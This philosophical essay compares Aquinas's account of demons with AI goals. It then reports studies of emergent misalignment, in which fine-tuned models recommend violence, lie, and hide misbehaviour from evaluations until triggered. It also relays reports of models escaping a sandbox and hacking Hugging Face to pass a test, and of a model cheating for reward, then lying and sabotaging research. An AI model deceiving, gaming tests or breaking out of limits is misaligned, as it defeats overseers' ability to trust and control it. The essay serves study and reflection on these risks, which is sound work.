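Few writers seem to have explicitly used the demons as a precedent for an intelligent machine with bad goals. Redding mentions Satan as an objection he has to answer. The essay *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* finds the demons' relevance to AI "rather more remote" than the angels', and uses stories of demonic manipulation to understand the pressure AI puts on human intellectual life. Satan also comes up in online arguments about the thesis, usually in a line or two, as someone who knows what is right and does the opposite. Perhaps the comparison is rare because people who defend the thesis don't need theology, while many people who know the theology doubt that machines can think.

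### Was the angels' sin a special case?

Costa could reply that the angels went wrong only about something above their nature. Lucifer's first sin concerned a happiness that only grace could give. It involved no mistake about what we can know by natural reason, such as the wrongness of exterminating a species. A superintelligent machine would presumably not be offered supernatural happiness, so it would have no occasion to sin as Lucifer did.

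This is the best reply available, but it depends on Garrigou-Lagrange's view that an angel with only natural goods to choose from would not have sinned. De Lubac disputed that view.

Even if Garrigou-Lagrange was right, the reply still has to account for what the demons did next. According to Aquinas, Lucifer's envy made him grieve over the good of human beings and over the way God uses them for his own glory. In *On the Wickedness of Demons*, a set of extracts from a later part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that demons attack people out of malice and try to stop their progress out of envy, and that the devil always tempts people in order to harm them.

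Anyone can recognise by natural reason that it is wrong to harm innocent people out of envy. The demons have more natural reason than anyone on earth, yet they do it anyway. Their original sin may have been about something supernatural, but it led to ordinary wrongs. Similarly, a violinist who cannot bear to lose a competition may damage a rival's instrument, even if he has never doubted that doing so is wrong.

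A defender of Costa can answer that all this later malice depends on the first sin. If Lucifer had never refused God's gift, he would never have envied anyone, and his natural knowledge would have kept guiding a good will. This answer is consistent and fits what Aquinas says. But the mind it describes is safe because its will was good from the start, and its intelligence only helps keep that will good.

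Aquinas thought the angels' wills began well because God made them, but he allowed that a badly made thing can go wrong from the start. Human engineers make mistakes, so by this reasoning nobody could assume that a thinking machine's will would start out right.

Aquinas would probably reject the example, because he thinks only God can create an intellect. Costa could do the same. But Costa's argument would then apply only to minds that God had made, so it would be no reason to feel safe about a powerful machine that planned brilliantly but had no intellect in Aquinas's sense.

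### Could a demon want paperclips?

Aquinas and Bostrom disagree most clearly about how many different goals an intelligent agent could have. For Aquinas, everything with a nature tends towards some good. Fire and foxes tend towards particular goods, which can bring evil with them, since fire destroys what it burns and a fox gets its food by cunning. An intelligent being, by contrast, naturally tends towards goodness in general, so even when it chooses badly, it chooses something for the good it sees in it. Every such being also wants to be happy.

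Aquinas gives examples of things that Lucifer could not have wanted. Even if Lucifer had been able to become God's equal, he would not have wanted to, because becoming a different kind of thing would have meant ceasing to exist. A donkey doesn't want to be a horse, Aquinas says, since it would no longer be itself. Lucifer also could not have wanted to be free of every superior. No creature can exist without depending on God, so he would have been wanting his own destruction.

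The demons also have no interest in money or sex. They enjoy seeing people give in to greed and lust only because these sins harm people. Aquinas thinks demons themselves are drawn only to pride, envy and the sins that come from those two.

Some of these limits come from the angels' intelligence. A person overcome by passion may want something impossible, but Lucifer knew too much to do so. On Bostrom's graph, then, some goals would disappear as intelligence increased.

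Bostrom can accept a few exceptions. He says that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But wanting paperclips is not contradictory. Aquinas would have to say that an angel could make paperclips its final end only if it expected them to make it happy, and an angel presumably understands paperclips well enough to know that they wouldn't.

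Aquinas thought a will could look for happiness in the wrong place and be miserable when it got there, as the demons are. A paperclip maximiser that got its paperclips would not be disappointed in this way. Saying that it seeks happiness and finds it in paperclips would reconcile the two views by making Aquinas's principle true of any agent, but only if "happiness" means whatever an agent pursues, which is broader than what Aquinas meant.

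In Aquinas's terms, Bostrom's machine is more like the fox than the demon. It tends towards one particular good, pursues it with extreme skill, and does harm only as a side effect. Yudkowsky writes that when such a machine takes a person apart for raw materials, it is only working out how to get more paperclips, not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. It would leave us alone if we were neither useful nor a threat to it, but a demon would not, because it cannot stand our being happy.

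Aquinas's demons also fit poorly with the strong form of the thesis, in which an agent with a bad goal needs no special flaw. Their wicked wills distort their practical judgment, and pride makes them judge rashly what God will do, so they would sometimes do worse than equally intelligent good angels. Scotus's Lucifer fits the strong form much better, since he could see everything clearly and still prefer himself.

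### Knowing what is right and not caring

The demons seem to be good evidence, within the Christian tradition, that moral knowledge does not ensure moral conduct. They understand the basic principles of morality by nature and know that they have sinned, but they keep sinning.

Aquinas would add two qualifications. He thinks a demon that knows a general principle still misjudges the particular act when it chooses to do wrong. He also thinks that one kind of knowledge, the gift of wisdom, does bring love with it, and that anyone who sees God as he is can no longer turn away from him. But no creature can gain that wisdom or that vision through its own intelligence.

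Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them must be moved to act on them. His reason is that an agent might plan perfectly but lack whatever faculty this full understanding requires. A demon without the gift of wisdom would be an agent of this kind.

Some philosophers think a superintelligence would have the faculty for recognising moral truths. Their argument starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Anyone fully rational would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Bentham's Bulldog argues that, in the same way, a mind millions of times more intelligent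 than the best mathematicians would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

A machine could answer that it is rational only about means. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would be a strange gap. To take over the world, the machine would need to know mathematics and what is possible. Nobody discovers such truths by looking at the physical world, so a mind that can work them out should be able to do the same with moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog still gives the orthogonality thesis about an even chance of being true.

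The comparison with mathematics is less convincing than it looks, because someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic will run into a contradiction sooner or later, while a paperclip maximiser need never contradict itself. It isn't clear what would alert the maximiser to its mistake, and even if something did, it might not care.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung bases his defence of the thesis on the difference between being able to say what one ought to do and wanting to do it. He accepts that a superintelligence might be better than any human at moral reasoning, and might write the best papers in ethics and give excellent advice. But the thesis concerns the agent's final goals, not its skill at moral reasoning.

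Dung also accepts that such a machine could reconsider its goals, as people do, but he doubts that it would have any motive to change them. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge a change of goal by the number of paperclips that would result, and a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win, which gives him no reason to start supporting the other side, since he might then play for them.

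Feser described the demons in much the same way, as judging everything by an ultimate end they have already chosen. But a demon also has a natural desire for happiness, which its chosen end does not satisfy. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, the demon therefore has a reason to change, which makes its refusal harder to explain.

Dung's reply is weakest in assuming that something can motivate an agent only by serving goals the agent already has. Many realists would deny this, and Dung states it only conditionally. People do seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise, but hunger strikers are a difficult case for this view. He also answers, more plausibly, that human beings and AI systems are very different, so what is true of our goals may not be true of theirs.

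Dung then considers a more technical argument from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Suppose that moral realism is true and that we can know moral truths. Suppose also a strong form of moral internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. A superintelligence would then know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. Philosophers take all of these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more divided about internalism, with 41 per cent for it and 45 per cent against.

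Dung answers with an example that internalists already have to deal with, a professor of moral philosophy who knows every argument, gives students wise advice, and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that when he says "I ought to keep my promise", he is not making a genuine moral judgment, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people think. They can say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but Dung writes that this is "not comforting".

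Dung's answer works against the strong internalism he describes, because that view determines only what we call the machine's judgment, not what the machine will do. In Aquinas's account, the devil knows that he has sinned but does not see his sin as evil. An internalist could explain this puzzle by saying that the devil has all the information that goes into a moral judgment but never quite makes one.

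### How likely are bad goals?

Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis concerns which designs for a mind are possible, and that it implies nothing about which ones people will want to build. He thinks the thesis matters because it means that people could build a kind machine, but that if they tried and failed, the machine would not become kind by itself.

Anyone who thinks bad goals are *likely* needs further arguments. Bostrom argues that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human values. Dung points out that most leading AI systems have gone through some form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score its designers have chosen. Designers can choose almost any score. Some systems trained on video games have found ways to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as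 intended. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks from just any score.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, based partly on research into the mental deficits of psychopaths. If so, most systems that became highly intelligent would also acquire moral abilities. Dung notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, though it goes against the spirit of the thesis. He again replies that having moral abilities is different from being motivated to act morally.

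Aquinas also leans towards optimism, at least about angels. The last article of *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin* asks whether as many angels sinned as stood firm. An objector cites Aristotle's remark that evil is common and good is rare, and adds that there are more bad people than good ones, so the same should hold for angels. Aquinas accepts this about human beings but blames it on their senses. Most people know and pursue bodily pleasures, while only a few know the good found through reason. Angels have only an intellect, so no bodily pleasures compete with their natural inclination to the good, and most of them stood firm.

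This is the closest Aquinas comes to saying that a purer intelligence makes goodness more likely, but it isn't very close to Costa's conclusion. To show that Lucifer led the others astray, Aquinas quotes a verse from the Book of Revelation in which a dragon drags down a third of the stars. We would still be in serious danger if only a third of all superintelligent machines turned against us.

The angels' choices were also not independent of one another. Aquinas thinks the lesser rebels accepted Lucifer as their leader because they hoped to reach happiness by their natural powers under him, so Lucifer's bad choice led to many more. His expectation that most angels would stand firm also depends on his belief that their maker gave them an inclination to the good, and grace as well. Without that belief, we can't use his expectation to estimate how often another kind of intelligent agent would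 go wrong.

### Do people expect intelligent machines to be good?

Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to challenge what he saw as an instinctive feeling that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wanted people who felt this way to argue for it instead of assuming it. He also asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

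Myers and Everett tested whether people really have this instinct in nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants in all. In one study, 695 British adults read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read only that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent gave higher ratings for morality on a seven-point scale. Participants also inferred intelligence from morality, and thought an immoral Tom was particularly unintelligent.

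In a second study, 739 people rated the morality of Tom, who took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to superhuman, and of OmegaAI, which benefited from a breakthrough in machine learning. They rated both as more moral afterwards, and the increase was larger for the AI.

These results might only mean that people expect a more intelligent agent to understand morality better, and even a demon understands morality. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was wrong) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

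Participants still expected moral motivation to rise with intelligence. In a study of 353 people, once its other factors were set aside, high versus low intelligence accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of moral competence and about 16 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral motivation. When 362 others read about an AI or a man whose intelligence suddenly increased, the effect on perceived moral motivation was nearly twice as large for the AI (1.07 against 0.56 on a standard measure of effect size, on which 0.8 is usually considered large).

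People who have to rate an agent's morality knowing only its intelligence may be making the best guess they can. The final study is better evidence because its 365 participants rated directly what the increase in intelligence would change. They used a slider that ran from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased", with no change at the midpoint. On average they expected moral motivation to increase substantially, and by about the same amount for the man and the machine.

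This may be a reasonable guess about the AI systems people have actually used. Myers and Everett say that more capable models tend to match human moral judgments more closely, but they attribute this mainly to companies' work in training them to behave well. Someone who credits the intelligence itself will guess correctly only as long as companies keep doing that work. The participants' answers also don't strictly contradict Bostrom, whose thesis allows intelligence and goodness to go together in most cases.

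In the final study, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

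## Does the picture fit AI systems?

The participants in these studies assumed that a machine could have moral motives or lack them. Some Catholic philosophers would reject that assumption. A demon has an intellect and a bad will, but they hold that a machine has neither an intellect nor a will. Aquinas held that a rock is not blind, because rocks were never meant to see. By the same reasoning, a machine without a good will lacks nothing it ought to have.

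### Could a machine have a bad will?

In a Public Discourse essay about teaching Aquinas's angels, Dhananjay Jagannathan argues that there can be no mind without a will, just as there can be no animal that is completely passive in its surroundings. We meet particular horses through our senses, but to understand horses, the intellect must grasp what a horse is. He reasons that a mind that can do this is not limited to the impressions the world makes on it. It also uses its will to set its own goals instead of merely reacting to what is in front of it.

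Jagannathan finds neither power in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In his view, they recombine what people have written about the world without trying to grasp the world itself. Mistaking their output for thought is like mistaking an echo in a cave for the speech of the rocks. He also thinks they have no purposes of their own, just as a saucepan has a purpose only because people make and use it for cooking. Jagannathan thinks we rarely make the mistake of crediting saucepans with their own purposes but easily make it with language models, because we can't see how the models work.

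Jagannathan does notice one resemblance between these systems and the angels. Aquinas thought that angels do not really speak to people, because speech requires a body. They only produce sounds that people can understand, which is roughly what a language model does with words. But Jagannathan holds that an angel, unlike a language model, understands what it is conveying.

In his 2025 sequel, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan compares AI with what demons were supposed to do to people's minds. He finds a demon's power over the imagination more disturbing than its power over matter. Someone who acts on a false vision makes her own choice, but a manipulator has decided what her options are. He thinks phones and machine-written text now shape what people attend to and believe in a similar way, though without a hostile mind behind them. The comparison concerns the victim's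 loss of control, so it doesn't require the machine to resemble a demon in knowledge or will. Jagannathan says the alignment problem interests him as a fan of science fiction.

Pakaluk goes further and denies that there is any single machine that could be thinking. One request may go to a computer in Virginia and the next to one in Oregon. Both computers run the same model, but the model is only a set of numbers that can do nothing by itself, and each computer uses it to predict the next fragment of text. Pakaluk attributes the apparent reasoning to the real reasoning that people left in human language. His talk in Rome that June, *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, opened with the claim that artificial intelligence depends on natural intelligence. Elsewhere he calls it a "great folly" to suppose that a chatbot is truly a mind.

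The point about Virginia and Oregon is less damaging than it sounds, because a bank's software may also run on computers in several states and can still freeze a customer's account. Pakaluk may have shown that a language model is not a person, but we learn little from that about what it can do. He reports that every scholar he knows who works closely with an AI assistant is astonished by its apparent insight. He allows readers to call this "thought" as long as they don't suppose that the machine is alive or a person.

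The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) also distinguishes what AI can do from what it is. It describes AI systems that adapt to new situations and suggest solutions their programmers did not anticipate. It mentions the goal of artificial general intelligence, a single system that could do any task that human intelligence can, and notes that some people expect such a system to surpass us.

Pope Leo XIV addresses the difference between people and machines more directly in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that AI tools have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships (quoted in Loch, 2026, *Why the Pope worries AI could erode genuine human connection*). He adds that they have no moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil.

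Some of this would apply to a demon, which has no body either. But Aquinas's demons judge good and evil, however badly, and suffer pangs of conscience. If Leo is right, a machine is further from a good will than a demon is, because it lacks the capacity for one.

Levin writes in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* that the encyclical does not explicitly mention artificial general intelligence or catastrophic risk, although *Antiqua et Nova* mentioned both. Levin also reports that Leo refuses to call AI neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. On Leo's view, a machine can therefore do good or harm even though it has no conscience.

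### Does the danger depend on a will?

Someone who worries about AI can accept almost all of this objection. A heat-seeking missile has no will, but it is still dangerous to anyone near its target. A system could likewise be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and do great harm, without understanding anything in Aquinas's sense.

Even people who firmly deny that AI has a will sometimes describe the same danger. Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a blog post answering journalists' questions, objects to headlines about AI "taking control" because they suggest a will that does not exist. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions, depends on people for computing power, money and access. But the post warns that an agent will "blindly follow the goal" if nobody limits how it may do so. King Midas set no such limits when he wished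 that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he lost his food and his family.

The post concludes that people should set the limits, just as we can make drivers slow down to 30 kilometres an hour outside a school even if their cars can reach 300. The advice is sensible, but some AI systems have already got past such limits. In *When AI turns 'evil'*, the Catholic columnist Erlandson (2026) recounts a case from that July, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models got out, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI technology, because they had inferred that this would help them pass the test.

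OpenAI may have built the test environment badly, and a defender of the post could call that a human failure. But cars don't search for ways around a speed limit, and the more capable an AI system is at finding routes to its goal, the more of those routes its makers have to foresee.

Nothing in this account suggests that the models had anything against Hugging Face. They acted more like Aquinas's fox than like a demon. *AI is slipping beyond human control, and experts are alarmed* (Peck, 2026) discusses AI agents that hacked a technology company. Writing for a Catholic site, Peck also sees the danger in systems that pursue a single goal.

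The objection is still right about blame. A demon is responsible for what it does, but if a machine has no will, we have to hold its makers and users responsible. Jagannathan wants this, and he thinks talk of "alignment" distracts from a badly regulated industry. But the two concerns are compatible, because a regulator who wants to hold a company responsible for an AI system will also want to know whether the company could have predicted what the system would do.

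Aquinas thought that things without a will need something else to direct them to their end. A machine's makers seem to do this, but since 2025 researchers have repeatedly trained AI models to do one bad thing and found that the models also did many others they weren't trained to do.

### Training a model on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about the flaw.

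Afterwards the model also gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it recommended violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. None of this was in the training examples. Researchers call the effect "emergent misalignment".

How often the answers were misaligned depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions it picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions it chose in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and most of the answers to either set were not misaligned.

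Betley's team also trained models on comparison sets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they found no such effect when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The flaws alone therefore did not seem to be the cause. A locksmith who shows a class how a faulty lock fails is doing something quite different from one who quietly fits an identical lock to a customer's door.

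The educational comparison later proved less clear-cut. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the same educational examples, and it misbehaved when they added cues from its training to the test questions.

In their own experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein asked two versions of the same model to complete a sentence that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

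The effect is real but not universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models, training each one twice. Only two showed it both times, and these were among the largest. Any likeness to Aquinas's view that the strongest angel became the most wicked is probably accidental. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the effect and size among eight smaller models, and the two most recent models in their study changed least.

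Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

To explain this, the researchers looked at the model's internal activity and found a pattern that was most active when the model processed speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the model's imitation of villains, because villains are likely to give bad advice,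 and the model then shows their other habits too.

If this is right, the nearest thing to a bad will in these models is a role they learned from human writing. Some researchers instead think the model picks up the intention that the bad examples imply, and others look for the cause in the training process.

Erlandson's column reported findings like these in Catholic newspapers. He quotes a talk by Chloe Lubinski of the AI company Anthropic about a model that kept earning rewards for cheating on coding tasks and began to lie and sabotage research. Lubinski also mentions models that were trained on bad code and went on to praise dictators and argue that machines should enslave people. Erlandson calls such a system "evil" and uses the story to explain why the Pope wrote an encyclical on AI, but he doesn't mention demons.

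Lubinski adds that the cheating model did not turn bad in this general way when its training presented cheating as an allowed part of a game. Similarly, the monk who prays in the garden during the chapel service breaks no rule if the abbot has given him permission, even though he is doing exactly what a disobedient monk would do.

### Did the models keep their abilities?

To resemble Aquinas's demons, a model would have to behave worse after training but remain just as capable. A model with damaged abilities might also give terrible answers, just as a confused doctor might prescribe the wrong drug without meaning harm.

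Domingues and colleagues complain that many studies don't distinguish lying from ignorance. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley's team found that misaligned models scored worse on a test of truthfulness. But either lying or ignorance could lower a model's score, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

Three studies from 2026 measured ability separately from bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen sets of bad examples and tested them on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions. Six models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores, averaged over the thirteen sets. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest increase in bad behaviour of the eight, so its misbehaviour is hard to explain by lost ability.

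The worst-behaved model, Ministral-3-14B, had lost 6.7 points, and incompetence may explain some of its bad answers. The share of answers that made sense also fell in every model, from a tiny drop in one whose behaviour had hardly changed to about 27 percentage points in another. A model can apparently keep most of its test scores and still make sense less often in conversation.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found a sharper separation in two smaller models. They trained one version of each model on answers a malicious character might give to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and another on answers that were merely wrong. The malicious versions did almost as well as before on a broad test of academic knowledge. The versions trained on wrong answers did worse but showed hardly any malice.

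This looks like the difference between a physician who turns to poisoning and one who has forgotten medicine. But Su's team deliberately put malice into the examples, so it is less surprising that the models reproduced it. Wang's team found that wrong advice alone made GPT-4o malicious, so the contrast may not hold for every model.

In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst, over 60 per cent were, while its general ability hardly changed.

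The trained model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it had retained some of the truth: when it had to choose from a list, it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a demon that lies about what it knows.

The team then taught the model single false facts about recent events, using two sets of examples. One set came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other coherently described a world in which the fact was true. For eleven of the twelve facts, the model behaved better after training on the second set. It also came closer to registering the false fact as true.

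Two railway clerks might tell passengers that a late train is on time. One knows it is late but has been ordered to say otherwise by her manager, and the other believes a departure board that is wrong, so only the first is lying. The models that misbehaved more were closer to the first clerk's position, which fits the traditional view that the demons' problem is malice, not ignorance.

The team also used a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it registers a statement as true. After the model was trained on wrong mathematics, the probe distinguished wrong answers from right ones less reliably, although the model still favoured the right ones on the multiple-choice test. Two measures of what the model "believes" therefore gave different results. This complicates the comparison with demons, because Aquinas held that a demon sees directly what a thing is, which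 leaves no similar doubt about what it knows.

### Can further training reverse the change?

Wang's team made a version of GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of good advice about health lowered it to 0.5 per cent, although the original problem had nothing to do with health. In this respect the model differs from Aquinas's demons, who he thought could never return to good.

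Other researchers have also found ways to undo the change quickly, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Developers may often be able to avoid the problem altogether by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models at intervals during training and found that the bad behaviour appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task.

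Two later studies make the cure look less complete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to correct it, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could corrupt the model again.

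Dubiński and colleagues found that corrective training can also hide misbehaviour. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a question contained cues that resembled the insecure-code training.

Mixing good examples in with the bad had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was asked to format its answers as code, 22 per cent were misaligned.

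The model in these experiments had learned to behave differently in different settings, and a request for a certain format was enough to bring out the worse behaviour. We don't need to suppose that it was deceiving anyone, like a demon that tells the truth to win someone's trust. A demon trying to deceive its examiners would be unlikely to reveal itself so easily. Whether or not a model is deceptive, good behaviour in a test does not show that it will behave well elsewhere.

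The contrast with the demons' obstinacy remains, but it is less simple than the first results suggested. More training changes these models, sometimes very quickly, but it is harder to tell whether it has removed the bad behaviour or only hidden it.

### Where a model differs from a demon

Aquinas traced Lucifer's sin to a single free choice and could explain it no further, but a model's bad behaviour has causes that researchers can investigate. They can change the training examples and see what happens, or find the stage of training at which the behaviour appears. Their findings lead back to the data and the people who chose it. In this respect, a misaligned model is more like a leg that limps because it was badly formed, an explanation Aquinas rejected for the angels.

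When a model goes wrong, the people responsible for it may not have chosen that result either, whereas in the traditional story every evil in the demons goes back to somebody's decision to turn away from God. Leo XIV writes, in words that Erlandson quotes, that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built, and that even their designers have only a limited understanding of how they work. A company could unknowingly train a model on careless code and end up with a system that lies about other things.

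An AI model's abilities are also uneven. It may answer a hard question and fail an easier one, and its abilities can change with further training. Even its knowledge of a single fact can be patchy. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, favoured the true answer in a list but wrote a false one when answering without the list. Aquinas can ask whether the fall left a demon's intellect whole because, for him, there was a definite whole to begin with. With a model, we can only compare particular abilities before and after training.

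The models' bad behaviour isn't uniform either. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds, including deception, flattery, discrimination and abuse. They compared pairs of trained models that had exactly the same overall rate of misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, and in 68 per cent of the pairs the models differed substantially in at least one kind. The newer Gemma-4-31B changed little in most respects but became much more deceptive.

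Aquinas's demon is far more consistent than these models, because it directs everything towards one ultimate end. A model that gives a murderous answer to one question in twenty and sensible answers to the rest doesn't obviously have an ultimate end. The experiments show a change in what the models tend to say, but they don't show that the models have acquired an evil goal. A more capable agent might pursue one goal more steadily, which would make it more like Aquinas's demon.

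Finally, people can change a model's goals by retraining it without its consent, whereas Dowd suggested that God would need a demon's consent to restore it. Wang's team did not have to persuade GPT-4o that its advice had been bad. Leo XIV and Jagannathan would not find this strange, because they think a model has no will to override.

Retraining can make an AI model better or worse. On Aquinas's account, demons cannot repent and good angels can no longer fall, so AI models are closer to Origen's picture, in which wills can always turn either way. Training on a few thousand examples can make a well-behaved model malicious, and once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can no longer control who retrains it or for what purpose.
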